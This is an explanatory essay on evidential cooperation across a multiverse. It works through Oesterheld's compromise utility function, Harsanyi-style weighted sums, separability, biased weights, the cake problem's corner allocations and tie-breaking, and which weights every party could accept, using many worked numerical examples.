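Ideally, an evidential decision theorist would calculate the expected utility of each act directly, as she can in the donation game. In the cake problem, she would need to know the probability of each combination of boxes the others might send, given each box she might send. She can't get those probabilities from the players' resemblance to one another. Oesterheld compares the compromise function to Nash equilibrium, which game theorists also use because they can't calculate expected utilities directly. He hopes that choosing a function will be easier to interpret as evidence about other people's choices, because it depends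 less on the details of anyone's situation than choosing a cake does.

Step 3 contains two assumptions. Oesterheld doesn't argue for the first, and he notes that asking for a compromise *utility function*, rather than some looser kind of compromise preference, already presupposes it. He supports the second by arguing that an agent who limits herself to functions satisfying ex ante Pareto has evidence that the others do the same, which is good news for her. This limit commits them only to never paying to switch from one lottery to another when everybody likes the first at least as much.

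Step 4 is Harsanyi's theorem, so the argument depends mainly on step 5. Oesterheld says it is "not necessarily the case" that others will choose the same function. Even if they do, they may not all arrive at the same joint plan, since they know different things about the multiverse and about one another. If my part of the plan is useful only when you do yours, a small misunderstanding could leave us both worse off than if we had never tried to cooperate.

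### Acting without knowing what the others do

The danger disappears if the parties' utilities have a certain structure. Let *x*₁ be what party 1 does in her part of the universe, *x*₂ what party 2 does in hers, and so on. Party *i*'s utility function is *additively separable* if we can write it as a sum of contributions, one from each location:

*u*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *u*ᵢ₁(*x*₁) + *u*ᵢ₂(*x*₂) + … + *u*ᵢₙ(*x*ₙ).

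Here *u*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the utility that party *i* gets from what party *j* does. The terms don't interact, so how much your act is worth to me doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

If every party's utility function has this form, so does the compromise function. Let the weights be *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ. Then

*U* = ∑ᵢ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ = ∑ᵢ *w*ᵢ ∑ⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ) = ∑ⱼ [∑ᵢ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ)].

The last step only changes the order in which we add the terms. The expression in square brackets depends only on what party *j* does, so it can serve as party *j*'s local objective. If every party maximizes her local objective, the total is as large as it can be, and no party has to know or guess what the others are doing.

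Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units of a resource, have utilities of this kind. Suppose they give Alice's utility a weight of 1 and Bob's a weight of 2. Spending *x* units on Bob's goals in one place lowers Alice's utility by *x* and raises Bob's by √(2*x*), so it changes the local objective by 2√(2*x*) − *x*. This is greatest when *x* is 2, which each of them can work out without knowing how much the other has. If both spend 2 units on Bob's goals, her utility is 11 and his is 4, which is one of the efficient outcomes in the earlier table.

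Bob's utility is separable because his returns diminish within each place but not across them. If his utility were instead √(2*x*), where *x* is the total amount spent on him across all places, the value of Alice's help would depend on how much he was spending on himself, and neither of them could find the right amount alone.

Oesterheld gives the example of someone who wants a certain mathematical conjecture to be settled somewhere in the multiverse but doesn't care about further proofs. With two civilizations, her utility is 0 if neither settles it and 1 if at least one does. Separability would require the two contributions to add up, so that the value of both settling it was 1 + 1 = 2. Whether I help her by working on the conjecture therefore depends on whether anybody else is working on it. Average utilitarians have the same problem, because the effect of a new happy life on the average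 depends on who else exists. Total utilitarians don't, because they add up everyone's well-being.

Oesterheld considers separability a severe restriction for people on Earth, who constantly affect one another's results, but a fairly natural assumption for civilizations that can't interact. The effects of such civilizations' actions can depend on one another only because of the values involved.

When separability fails, adopting the right compromise function may not help much. In his variant of the billion-dollar game, if exactly five of the 20 players ask for the prize, each of those five wins it; otherwise nobody wins. The obvious compromise function is the players' total winnings, and maximizing it requires exactly five players to ask. Every player already knew that, and the function doesn't determine which five should ask. The players can only randomize, as in the original game.

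Even with separability, each party has to know what the others want. Alice can ignore how much Bob has and what he does with it, but she needs to know his utility function and its weight to calculate her local objective.

### Two routes to a weighted sum

Someone who rejects step 3 because she doubts that a group should have a single ranking of lotteries can still reach a weighted sum by a geometric argument. The post *A fungibility theorem*, which credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, assumes only that the set of available policies is convex: for any two policies and any mixing proportions, some available policy gives every party that mixture of her utilities from the two. Any efficient policy then maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with non-negative weights.

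With two parties, we can plot the achievable combinations of utilities as a region in the plane. For any point on the region's Pareto frontier, the combinations that both parties would strictly prefer lie above and to the right of it, and none of them is in the region. A straight line through the point can therefore separate these combinations from the region. Some weighted sum of the two utilities is constant along this line, and no point in the region has a higher weighted sum than the points on the line. The weights can't be negative because everything above and to the right of the chosen point is on the other side of the line from the region.

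This route makes no assumption about how the group ranks anything. The parties only need to choose a Pareto-optimal point in this one decision. But the weights can be found only after someone has chosen that point. As Treutlein notes, they are unique if the frontier is smooth there. Harsanyi's evaluator instead starts with fixed weights and applies them to whatever options she faces.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai objected that a group can always choose efficiently without maximizing the same weighted sum each time. For example, two people might always pick the efficient option that gives them equal utility. If their options form a quarter circle of radius 1, they choose (0.71, 0.71), which maximizes the sum with equal weights. If the region is stretched so that the first person could get up to 2, they choose (0.89, 0.89), which maximizes a weighted sum only if the second person's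 utility counts four times as much as the first's, so no single set of weights fits both choices.

The reply on the post was that the two people should choose a policy before they know which options they will get. If the two regions are equally likely, the equal-utility rule gives each person an expected utility of 0.80, while fixed weights of 3 and 7 give them 0.85 and 0.84. People who care about expected utility therefore have a reason to agree on fixed weights in advance. Dai answered that different beliefs about the options would lead to different weights, and that there was little point in deriving weights from a bargain the parties had already struck, since they could simply carry it out.

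The second point is weaker for distant parties, who face many decisions that nobody else can foresee. The weights help them in the same way prices do. Once Alice knows that a unit of Bob's utility counts twice as much as one of hers, she can decide what to do about an opportunity that no bargain covered.

The set of achievable utilities may also fail to be convex, because parties who never interact can't toss a shared coin to decide between two joint plans, as people who can talk could. Suppose two parties must each choose left or right. They get utilities of 2 and 1 if both choose left, 1 and 2 if both choose right, and 0 each if their choices don't match. A shared coin would give each an expected utility of 1.5. If they toss separate coins, they match only half the time and expect 0.75 each. Treutlein's general definitions mistakenly treat the achievable utilities as convex even when the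 parties randomize independently. Additive separability removes the problem, because each party can randomize over her own contributions and the contributions add up.

### Why the weights must be the same

Neither route shows that different parties should use the *same* weights. Treutlein proves this for parties with additively separable utilities. Each party has a convex set of contributions she can make to everyone's utility, and she picks the one that maximizes a weighted sum. If all parties use the same positive weights, the total is Pareto optimal. If the boundaries of these sets are smooth and any two parties use different weights, the total is not Pareto optimal. (Multiplying all of one party's weights by the same number doesn't count as a difference, since it doesn't affect her choice.)

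The first half follows from the decomposition into local objectives. For the second half, suppose the total were Pareto optimal. By the geometric argument, it would maximize some weighted sum. Because the contributions add up, each party's contribution would have to maximize that same sum over her own set. At a smooth point, only one set of weights, up to rescaling, makes her choice optimal, so every party must have been using those weights.

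Suppose two parties can each choose any point on a quarter circle of radius 1. The first coordinate is that party's contribution to party 1's utility, and the second is its contribution to party 2's.

| Weights | Party 1 chooses | Party 2 chooses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts only her own utility | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Each counts her own utility double | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | (1.34, 1.34) |
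| Both count the two utilities equally | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Both count party 1's utility double | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1.79, 0.89) |

In the second row, both parties can still gain from trade. At the point party 1 has chosen, she could give up a tiny amount of her own utility to produce about twice as much for party 2, and party 2 could do the same for her. If both did, each would gain about twice what they gave up. Such trades run out only when both parties are giving up their own utility for the other's at the same rate, which means they share the same weights.

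If the frontiers are quarter circles, parties lose little by mildly favouring themselves. Those who count themselves double still get 82% of the gains they could have had from equal weights, and those who favour themselves by only 10% get more than 99%. The theorem doesn't show this, because it only identifies what is exactly optimal. Disagreement about weights wastes more when frontiers are nearly flat, since a small difference in weights can then redirect all of a party's resources.

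The last row is as efficient as the third, but party 2 gets less than the 1 she would have had without a compromise. Common weights can therefore be unfair, or even unacceptable to some parties, and finding weights that benefit everyone is a further problem.

### Favouring one's own values

Treutlein's proof came after the original proposal. In 2017 Oesterheld wrote that he was "moderately confident" that compromises with biased weights are always Pareto-suboptimal, but said he had no formal proof. His main argument was that biased agents can always trade again. If you and I each give the other's values some weight but still mostly pursue our own, we are still maximizing different functions, and our original reasons for compromising apply to the remaining difference.

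In his example, two agents in symmetric positions each sometimes choose between *x* units of utility for themselves and slightly more, *x* + ε, for the other. Say the choice is between 10 and 10.5. An agent who counts her own utility 10% extra values the first option at 11 and takes it. If both agents do this, each gets 10 when she could have had 10.5. Any bias toward oneself, however small, causes this kind of loss when ε is small enough.

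A biased compromise is suboptimal only if the agents face a choice that the bias changes. If each agent can either keep 10 units or give the other 20, even agents who count themselves one and a half times will give, because 20 is more than 15. Both get 20 and nothing is wasted, so not every biased compromise is suboptimal. Treutlein makes the corresponding point about his theorem, that slightly different weights can lead to the same choice where a frontier has a kink. Oesterheld's claim is more plausible for agents who will face a great many decisions, since some of these will probably be close enough for the bias to change them.

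The correlation between agents' decisions gives a further argument against biasing the weights towards one's own values. If I adopt a policy of favouring my own values, I get evidence that an agent devoted to art favours art and that an agent who hates suffering favours reducing it. To end up with common weights, the parties need a way of choosing them that gives the same answer whoever uses it. "Count party 1 double" meets this requirement, but the other parties have little reason to adopt it.

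An agent that weights every party's goals impartially may still spend more time on some than on others. Oesterheld points out that a value system may deserve a high weight and still have little effect on what the agent does, because the agent is too unsure what that system's adherents want.

### Is one agent's choice evidence about the others'?

The gains in the table go to parties who in fact all maximize the same function. An agent deciding whether to join them needs some reason to think her joining is evidence that the others will too.

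Defenders of the proposal usually look for a description of the choice that fits everyone's situation. In an example from *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), three agents with very similar ways of deciding face different options, and no two of them can help each other. One can clap her hands or do nothing. If clapping sends money to someone else, she can think of this as a choice between giving and keeping. The others can describe their options the same way, so her giving is evidence that the agent who can help her will also give.

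The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024) applies this idea to the compromise function. An agent could commit to doing her best from now on for the aggregate values of everyone she cooperates with in this way. If such commitments are possible, many agents naturally think of this one, and they are in similar positions when they decide whether to make it, then it doesn't matter that they will later face quite different options. The FAQ also mentions unpublished work according to which agents' options differ enough to make evidential cooperation irrelevant, though the FAQ's own conclusion is more optimistic.

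Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds) describes a procedure that agents could commit to. Each looks for a joint policy that is efficient, divides the gains fairly, and leaves every participant expecting to do better than she would by pursuing only her own values. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount, so it isn't obvious what sum would count as "cooperating" for Bob. If each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it, a natural solution is for Bob to send $2.33. Alice then expects to gain about 17 cents (half of $2.33, minus the $1 she pays), and Bob expects to gain the same (half of $5, minus the $2.33 he sends). Because the reasons for following the procedure don't involve anyone's particular situation, Finnveden thinks one agent's choice to follow it may be quite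 analogous to another's.

He also found a game in which the procedure seems to go wrong. Two players can make $2 each by cooperating in a way that costs a third player $2. If all three cooperate, they have only $3 to share, which is too little to give the first two $2 each without leaving the third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The first two do better by excluding the third, and each can take her own decision to do so as evidence that the other will too. So besides pursuing their own values or joining a compromise with everyone, agents may correlate with each other in forming a smaller coalition.

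Two agents can also make the same commitment and still maximize different functions. A commitment to maximize "the aggregate values of everyone I cooperate with" doesn't specify the weights, and by Treutlein's theorem, agents who choose different weights will waste some of the gains from compromise. An agent can therefore have evidence that others will compromise without having evidence that they will use the same weights.

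According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, ideal cooperators would all follow the same compromise function, but humans will have to use rough rules. The post warns against "superrationalizing", which means thinking you are following one rule when a different one actually guides you. Someone whose priorities are widely shared might adopt the rule of supporting whatever benefits the most value systems, and expect everyone else to do the same. If she accepted this crude rule only because it suits her, agents with unusual values had no similar reason to adopt it, so she can infer very little from her own choice about what they will do.

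Even a well-chosen function may have less appeal if an agent's choice is stronger evidence about some parties' choices than about others'. The explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* illustrates this with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each can take $1 for her own values or distribute $3 evenly over everyone's. Your choice makes each like-minded agent 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose as you do, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. Taking the dollar brings your values an expected $21, while distributing the $3 brings them about $30, nearly all of it from agents with different values. Taking the dollar would be better if the increase for agents with different values were less than about a third of the increase for like-minded agents. Chi Nguyen, one of the explainer's authors, believes the real ratio is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile,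 but the explainer describes its size as highly contested.

A difference of this kind also changes which weights are best, and can favor biased weights over equal ones. Suppose there are two groups of 100 agents, each agent has a quarter circle of options, and an agent's joining a compromise is evidence that 20 more of her own group and 10 more of the other group will join. (Finnveden uses influences of this size in an example about agents who want paperclips and agents who want staples.) Under equal weights, each of the 20 contributes 0.71 to her group's values rather than 1, a total loss of 5.9, while the 10 from the other group contribute 7.1 to those values, for a net gain of 1.2. If everyone counts her own group's utility double, the loss is 2.1 and the contribution is 4.5, for a net gain of 2.4. Members of both groups therefore expect to gain about twice as much from the biased compromise,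 even though equal weights would be better for all of them if everyone were certain to join.

On a quarter circle, the best degree of bias equals the ratio of the two influences, which is two to one in this example. This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, because ex ante Pareto in Oesterheld's version compares lotteries whose probabilities are the same for everyone, whereas here each agent thinks her own group is more likely to join than the other. The case for impartial weights seems to depend more on perfect correlation than the case for compromising at all does.

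Critics such as DiGiovanni think the ratio is far more lopsided than two to one. Jim Buhler argues for the same view in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, which he wrote in 2023 and published later with a warning that it may no longer reflect his opinions. He says two agents' decisions are linked only if both accept a non-causal decision theory, process information in similar ways and have come across similar evidence. Alice's decisions after lunch, for example, are plainly more likely to match those of Alice before lunch than those of a randomly chosen cooperator from another galaxy. Buhler infers that links between decisions usually come from a shared origin, such as common genes or experiences, which tends to produce shared values as well. Any linked agents with different values would be hard to identify, and their values would be hard to predict. He concludes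 that an agent's compromise function should probably not differ from her original utility function.

The lunch example shows that the link to a random stranger is weaker, but it doesn't show how much weaker the link is on average across all strangers who may exist. Buhler grants that his argument relies on intuition. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* takes the opposing view that successful agents tend to end up reasoning in similarly effective ways wherever they come from, much as unrelated animals can evolve the same features. Buhler accepts the comparison with evolution but draws the opposite lesson, since common descent usually explains why two animals look and behave exactly alike.

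## Linear values and all-or-nothing allocations

Even if all the parties adopt the same weighted sum, maximizing it may leave somebody with nothing, or may not determine what they should do. Both problems arise when the parties' values are *linear* in a resource, meaning that each further unit is worth as much to them as the last. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible may have linear values, since a thousandth planet full of happy people is worth as much to her as the first.

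Suppose party *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and gets *v*ᵢ units of utility from each unit of a resource. Giving her another unit adds *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ to the weighted sum, however much she already has. The party with the highest *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ should therefore get every unit. This is a *corner allocation*, in which each resource goes entirely to one use or one party. Splitting the resource is equally good only if two parties tie for first place, and a small change in the weights can put a different party first.

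### The cake problem worked out

The three players in Oesterheld's cake problem have linear values. Let *s* and *v* be the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake that a player ends up with.

| Player | Utility | Starts with | Starting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s* + 2*v* | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 |
| 2 | 4*s* + *v* | 3 vanilla | 3 |
| 3 | *s* + *v* | 1 strawberry | 1 |

A strawberry cake adds *w*₁, 4*w*₂ or *w*₃ to the weighted sum, depending on who eats it, and a vanilla cake adds 2*w*₁, *w*₂ or *w*₃. Unless there is a tie, the sum is largest when one player gets both strawberry cakes and one player, possibly the same one, gets all four vanilla cakes. With three players and two flavours, at least one player gets nothing and would have done better to keep her own cake. With equal weights, for instance, player 2 gets all the strawberry and player 1 gets all the vanilla, so the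 utilities are 8, 8 and 0.

Weights that allow everyone to gain must therefore produce a tie. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 2, a strawberry cake adds 2 to the weighted sum whether player 2 or player 3 eats it, and a vanilla cake adds 2 whether player 1 or player 3 eats it. One optimal division gives player 1 two vanilla cakes, player 2 one strawberry cake, and player 3 one strawberry and two vanilla. The utilities are 4, 4 and 3, so everyone gains. But if player 3's weight changes by half a percent, this division is no longer optimal.

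| Player 3's weight | Strawberry goes to | Vanilla goes to | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | player 2 | player 1 | 8, 8, 0 |
| 2 | players 2 and 3, in any proportion | players 1 and 3, in any proportion | many possibilities, including 4, 4, 3 |
| 2.01 | player 3 | player 3 | 0, 0, 6 |

The redistribution Oesterheld mentions, which gives utilities of 5, 4 and 2, scores 11 with these weights, while the best divisions score 12. Player 1 could still gain by swapping her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, which would make the utilities 6, 4 and 2. No positive weights could make Oesterheld's redistribution optimal, because player 1 should have strawberry only if *w*₁ is at least *w*₃, and player 3 should have vanilla only if *w*₃ is at least 2*w*₁.

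Oesterheld concludes that if the players already know who owns which cakes, no weights reliably benefit all of them. The weights 1, 1/2 and 2 allow a good result for everyone, but the weighted sum is also 12 if player 3 gets all the cake. A player who only wants to maximize the sum has no reason to prefer either result.

### Mismatched choices

Suppose the players settle on utilities of 4, 4 and 3. Player 2 should then receive one strawberry cake, but players 1 and 3 each have one, and it is unclear which of them should send it. Player 3 might keep hers while player 1 sends hers to player 3, each expecting the other to supply player 2. Player 2 has given away her three vanilla cakes, so she ends up with nothing, even though the weighted sum is still 12.

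Treutlein gives a simpler example, in which each of two parties can produce any pair of utilities that add up to 1, including pairs with a negative number. Both get 0 without a compromise, and they aim for a total of (1, 1). They can reach it if party 1 contributes (2, −1) and party 2 contributes (−1, 2), or if each contributes (0.5, 0.5). If party 1 follows the first plan and party 2 the second, the total is (2.5, −0.5), which leaves party 2 worse off than without a compromise.

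He proves that such mismatches still produce efficient outcomes if utilities are additively separable. Suppose the target maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with positive weights. Then, as in his proof about common weights, any contribution that could be part of reaching the target must maximize the same sum. Any combination of such contributions therefore maximizes it too, so the result is efficient even if it is not the one the parties wanted.

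He also proves that mismatches can't change the result if the set of achievable utilities is *strictly convex*, meaning its boundary has no straight stretches. If two combinations of suitable contributions gave different totals, both totals would maximize the weighted sum, and so would every point on the line between them, which would make that line a straight stretch of the boundary.

Economists have studied a similar problem with market prices. According to *The Invisible Hand of Dynamic Market Pricing* (2015), buyers who are indifferent between several purchases must coordinate how they break ties, even at prices that balance supply and demand. In one of its examples, the only balancing price for an item leaves both potential buyers indifferent to buying it, so both may decline. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (2015) describes a market with as many goods as buyers, in which half the buyers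 choose the same good if they all break ties at random. These failures are wasteful because some goods go unsold while several people want the same one. In the cake problem, each cake has one owner who decides where it goes, so a mismatch affects only who benefits.

Treutlein expects exact ties to be rare in practice. A tie causes trouble only if the parties' individual frontiers have flat stretches with exactly the same slope, and each frontier has at most countably many of these stretches. This would be a good argument if the slopes were unrelated, but linear values give us a reason to expect them to match. Moving a vanilla cake from player 3 to player 1 costs player 3 one unit of utility and gives player 1 two, whoever owned the cake. Similarly, if two parties want different things made from the same kind of matter, the rate at which one party's loss becomes the other's gain may be the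 same in every galaxy. Choosing weights that avoid a tie also doesn't help in the cake problem, because someone then gets nothing.

### Ways to break a tie

A simple rule is to divide each cake equally among the players who tie for it. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 2, players 2 and 3 each get half of every strawberry cake, and players 1 and 3 each get half of every vanilla cake. The utilities are then 4, 4 and 3, and no player has to guess what the others are sending. Treutlein likewise suggests that (0.5, 0.5) might stand out as the natural contribution in his example. If the cakes could not be cut, each owner could toss a coin for each cake. The expected utilities would be the same, but player 2 would have a one-in-four chance of getting no strawberry cake.

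The result of equal division depends on how we count the parties. Suppose a fourth player has no cake, but has the same tastes and weight as player 3. Each cake now has three claimants, so players 1 and 2 each get a utility of 2.67, less than the 3 they started with.

The rule also requires the weights to be exactly right, but the parties have to guess one another's values from afar. A player who puts player 3's weight at 1.99 sees no tie and sends her nothing. If many parties made small, independent errors, roughly half would err in each direction, and the results might average out. But evidential cooperation is supposed to work because the parties reason alike, so they may also make the same mistakes.

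Treutlein prefers to choose a point on the Pareto frontier directly and derive weights afterwards if they are needed. One rule for choosing a point is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. It selects (1, 1) in his example, and in the cake problem it gives the players about 4.8, 6.7 and 1.9. That point maximizes the weighted sum with weights 1, 1/2 and 2, but so do many others, so the players could not have found it from the weights alone. The solution also varies continuously with the parties' options and the disagreement point, so a small mistake about either changes it only slightly.

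The players could also imagine trading in a market where one strawberry cake exchanges for one and a half vanilla cakes. Players 1 and 3 both want to sell their strawberry cakes at this price, and player 2 can buy both with her three vanilla cakes. The utilities are then 5, 8 and 1.5. Each player's budget is the value of her own cakes, and it determines how much of a tied flavour she gets. *Price Competition in Linear Fisher Markets* (2024) describes a general result of this kind. When buyers have linear values and fixed budgets, there may be several equilibrium allocations, but each buyer gets the same utility in all of them.

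The Nash solution and the imaginary market lead to different divisions, so the players would still need to agree on a method. They would also need a convention about who sends what, such as moving as little cake as possible.

### Diminishing returns

Ties matter much less if the parties value each further unit less than the last. *The Economy's Potential* (2022) gives an example in which two people divide 3 units of good *x* and 3 units of good *y*. The first person's utility is 2 log *x* + log *y*, and the second's is log *x* + 2 log *y*. If the first person's weight is α and the second's is 1 − α, the best division gives the first person 6α/(1 + α) units of *x* and 3α/(2 − α) units of *y*. The table compares these amounts with what she would get if the utilities were 2*x* + *y* and *x* + 2*y*.

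| First person's weight | Her *x* and *y* with logarithmic utilities | Her *x* and *y* with linear utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.38 and 0.53 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.4 | 1.71 and 0.75 | 3 and 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 |
| 0.6 | 2.25 and 1.29 | 3 and 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.47 and 1.62 | 3 and 3 |

With logarithmic utilities, another unit of *x* is worth less to her the more she has. In the best division, the last bit of each good adds the same amount to the weighted sum whoever receives it. The best division therefore shifts gradually as the weights change.

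Only one of the parties needs to have diminishing returns. In Treutlein's example, Alice's utility is linear, but Bob's returns diminish in each place. If Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is *w*, each of them should spend *w*²/2 units on Bob's goals, as long as Bob has that much to spend. Alice's utility is then 15 − *w*² and Bob's is 2*w*. Raising *w* from 2 to 2.1 only lowers Alice's utility from 11 to 10.59 and raises Bob's from 4 to 4.2. Any weight between about 1.58 and 2.24 makes both of them better off than at the disagreement point, so they can both benefit even if they get the weight somewhat wrong.

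### Specialization

Corner allocations are not always harsh. In the linear column of the table, each person gets all of the good she prefers at any weight between 1/3 and 2/3. Both can do well because they value different things. Parties can also both do well when they differ in what they are good at producing.

Suppose two parties, A and B, can each carry out nine projects. Project number *k* can produce either *k* units of utility for A or 10 − *k* for B. If each party works only for itself, each gets 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If both maximize the equally weighted sum, they carry out projects 6 to 9 for A and projects 1 to 4 for B, which gives each of them 60. Project 5 adds the same amount to the sum whichever party benefits, and if each party uses its own fifth project for itself, both end up with 65. If both fifth projects benefit the same party, the other still gets 60. A's weight would have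 to rise by half before project 4 also added the same amount either way.

These gains come from comparative advantage, since each project goes to the values it serves best in relative terms. Values are linear here too, but no single resource matters much. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019) studies this structure in general. Two people can efficiently share two objects only if both value the objects in the same ratio. If all the ratios differ, they share at most one object, so there are seven efficient patterns for dividing three objects, four without sharing and three with one shared object. Among *n* people, there are at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 cases of sharing, however many objects there are.

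Different abilities can also widen the range of weights that benefit both agents. In another of Oesterheld's problems, two agents can each order some vanilla cake for themselves or 20% more for the other. Suppose an order for oneself is 1 unit, and each unit is worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second. If the first agent's weight is between 1.67 and 2.4 times the second's, each orders for the other, and both get 1.2 units instead of 1. Without the 20% advantage, this range would shrink to the single ratio of 2, at which the two options are tied and the agents have nothing to gain.

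Oesterheld suspects that weights that give everyone equal gains exist mainly when the parties' expected utilities vary continuously with the weights. Uncertainty can make this variation smoother. If a party doesn't yet know which of a great many different projects she will face, a small change in the weights alters her plans for only a few of them, so expected utilities change gradually even though each project is all-or-nothing.

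Specialization is risky, however, if cooperation might fail, because an agent's comparative advantage may lie in work she considers worthless or even harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk post on cooperation heuristics therefore recommends that she take on such work only if she is particularly confident that others will do their part. A safer option is to work on priorities that several value systems share, since she then accomplishes something she cares about even if nobody reciprocates. But if everybody does this, values that few people share, or that are hard to promote, may get no help. People who hold those values benefit only if other agents notice the rare occasions when they are unusually well placed to promote them.

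### Linear and easily satisfied values

Trade looks especially promising between parties with linear values and parties who are easily satisfied. In Forethought's 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise*, one group wants a pleasant society of a familiar kind and another wants as much well-being as possible. If the first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other galaxy we can reach, both get nearly everything they want. An easily satisfied group that already controls enough for its purposes gains little from such a deal, but it also gives up little. Across a multiverse, both sides gain more if the easily satisfied party, like Bob, wants a little in every region, including those it can't reach.

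Forethought is much less hopeful about trade between two linear views. If each view needs its own very particular arrangement of matter, a compromise is hardly better than each view keeping its own resources. One exception is a *hybrid good*, which serves both views. In Stuart Armstrong's series on *acausal trade*, one agent wants staples and another wants green things, so they can make green staples. Views that seem close may have no such option. Two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship serves both gods. Linear views can also trade if they value different resources, such as rocky planets and beautiful regions of space.

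Agents with linear values do have one advantage as trading partners, which Armstrong points out. They value a 1% chance that 100 distant agents will help as much as the certainty that one will. An agent whose utility is the square root of the total help she gets values the gamble only a tenth as much as the certainty, so she has less reason to trade with agents who may not exist.

Linear values may also become more common as civilizations grow richer. Forethought argues that people with enormous wealth will use up opportunities with quickly diminishing returns and spend most of their remaining wealth on whatever they value with the least diminishing returns. Their goal need not be altruistic, since someone might want to own as many galaxies as possible. People who would be content with a modest share if they bargained today might therefore be much harder to satisfy once they were very rich.

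## Weights that every party could accept

Harsanyi's evaluator doesn't need anyone's consent. A government that maximizes a weighted sum of its citizens' utilities can tax one citizen to help another, and ex ante Pareto doesn't forbid this, because the two citizens disagree about the tax. But nobody can tax a civilization beyond the observable universe. If its inhabitants expect the compromise to leave them worse off, they have no reason to take part, and anyone counting on their help won't get it.

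A voluntary compromise therefore has to satisfy a *participation constraint* for each party, meaning that she must expect at least as much utility from the compromise as she would get at the disagreement point. Weights are *admissible* if the outcome they produce satisfies all of these constraints.

### The weights Alice and Bob would accept

In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Acting alone, they get utilities of 10 and √10. If Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is *w*, maximizing the weighted sum gives her a utility of 15 − *w*² and him 2*w*.

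With equal weights, Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 2. Bob would lose more than a third of what he can get alone, so he refuses. He accepts only if *w* is at least 1.58, and Alice accepts only if it is at most √5, or about 2.24. Harsanyi's theorem allows any non-negative weights, but Alice and Bob both accept only those within these limits.

Now suppose that Alice has 5 units and Bob has 10. Together they can achieve the same combinations of utilities as before, because neither cares which place a contribution comes from. Alone, Alice can now get 5 and Bob can get √20, or about 4.47. The admissible values of *w* now run from 2.24 to 3.16. The old and new ranges meet only at √5, where Alice gains nothing in the first case and Bob gains nothing in the second. So to work out which weights are acceptable, we need to know what each party controls, as well as the parties' values and joint options.

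Admissible weights exist whenever the achievable utilities form a convex set that includes the disagreement point. Some efficient outcome is then at least as good for everyone as disagreement, and by the geometric argument it maximizes some weighted sum. With linear values, the weights may have to produce an exact tie, as in the cake problem. Treutlein leaves out any party who can't gain unless someone else loses, since that party has no reason to join. The others can all gain at once, because if one outcome helps Alice without hurting anybody and another does the same for Bob, a mixture of the two helps both.

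### Why normalizing utilities is not enough

A popular way to choose weights is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale and add them up. Range normalization, used in relative utilitarianism, scales each party's utilities from 0 to 1. Variance normalization gives each party's utilities the same variance over the available options. Oesterheld calls research on variance normalization promising because, under certain assumptions, it is the only method that gives all parties equal voting power. Another argument for it, from the Center on Long-Term Risk post on cooperation heuristics, is that it gives extra weight to rare opportunities to do a lot for values that are hard to promote.

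But equal voting power doesn't guarantee that everyone benefits. In Alice and Bob's problem, her utility can range from 0 to 15 and his from 0 to 7.63, so range normalization gives him 1.96 times her weight. If we treat every way of spending the two stocks of resources as equally likely, her utility has 2.5 times the standard deviation of his, so variance normalization gives him 2.5 times her weight.

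| Method | Bob's weight relative to Alice's | Alice's and Bob's utilities | If Alice has 10 units and Bob 5 | If Alice has 5 units and Bob 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 1 | 14 and 2 | Bob loses | Bob loses |
| Range | 1.96 | 11.14 and 3.93 | Both gain | Bob loses |
| Variance | 2.5 | 8.75 and 5 | Alice loses | Both gain |

Neither method depends on who owns the resources, so each gives the same weights in both cases. Since the two admissible ranges barely touch, any method that ignores ownership must fail to benefit both parties in at least one case.

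Treutlein illustrates this with a different example. Player 1 can either keep her own utility at 0 and reduce player 2's by 3, or give up 1 unit and leave player 2's utility unchanged. Player 2 can either gain 3 units without affecting player 1, or gain 2 and reduce player 1's utility by 3. If each player maximizes her own utility, both end up with 0. The two players' utilities have the same variance over the four possible outcomes, so variance normalization weights them equally. The sum is then largest if player 1 gives up 1 unit and player 2 gains 3, which leaves player 1 with −1 and player 2 with 3.

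For player 1 to accept, the weighted sum must be at least as high at (0, 0) as at (−1, 3). This requires 0 ≥ −*w*₁ + 3*w*₂, so her weight must be at least three times player 2's. Even then she gains nothing, because 0 is the most she can get in any outcome. This weakens the example, because a defender of variance normalization could say that player 1 should never have been a party to the compromise. The defender can't say this about Alice, who loses under variance normalization even though other weights would benefit both her and Bob.

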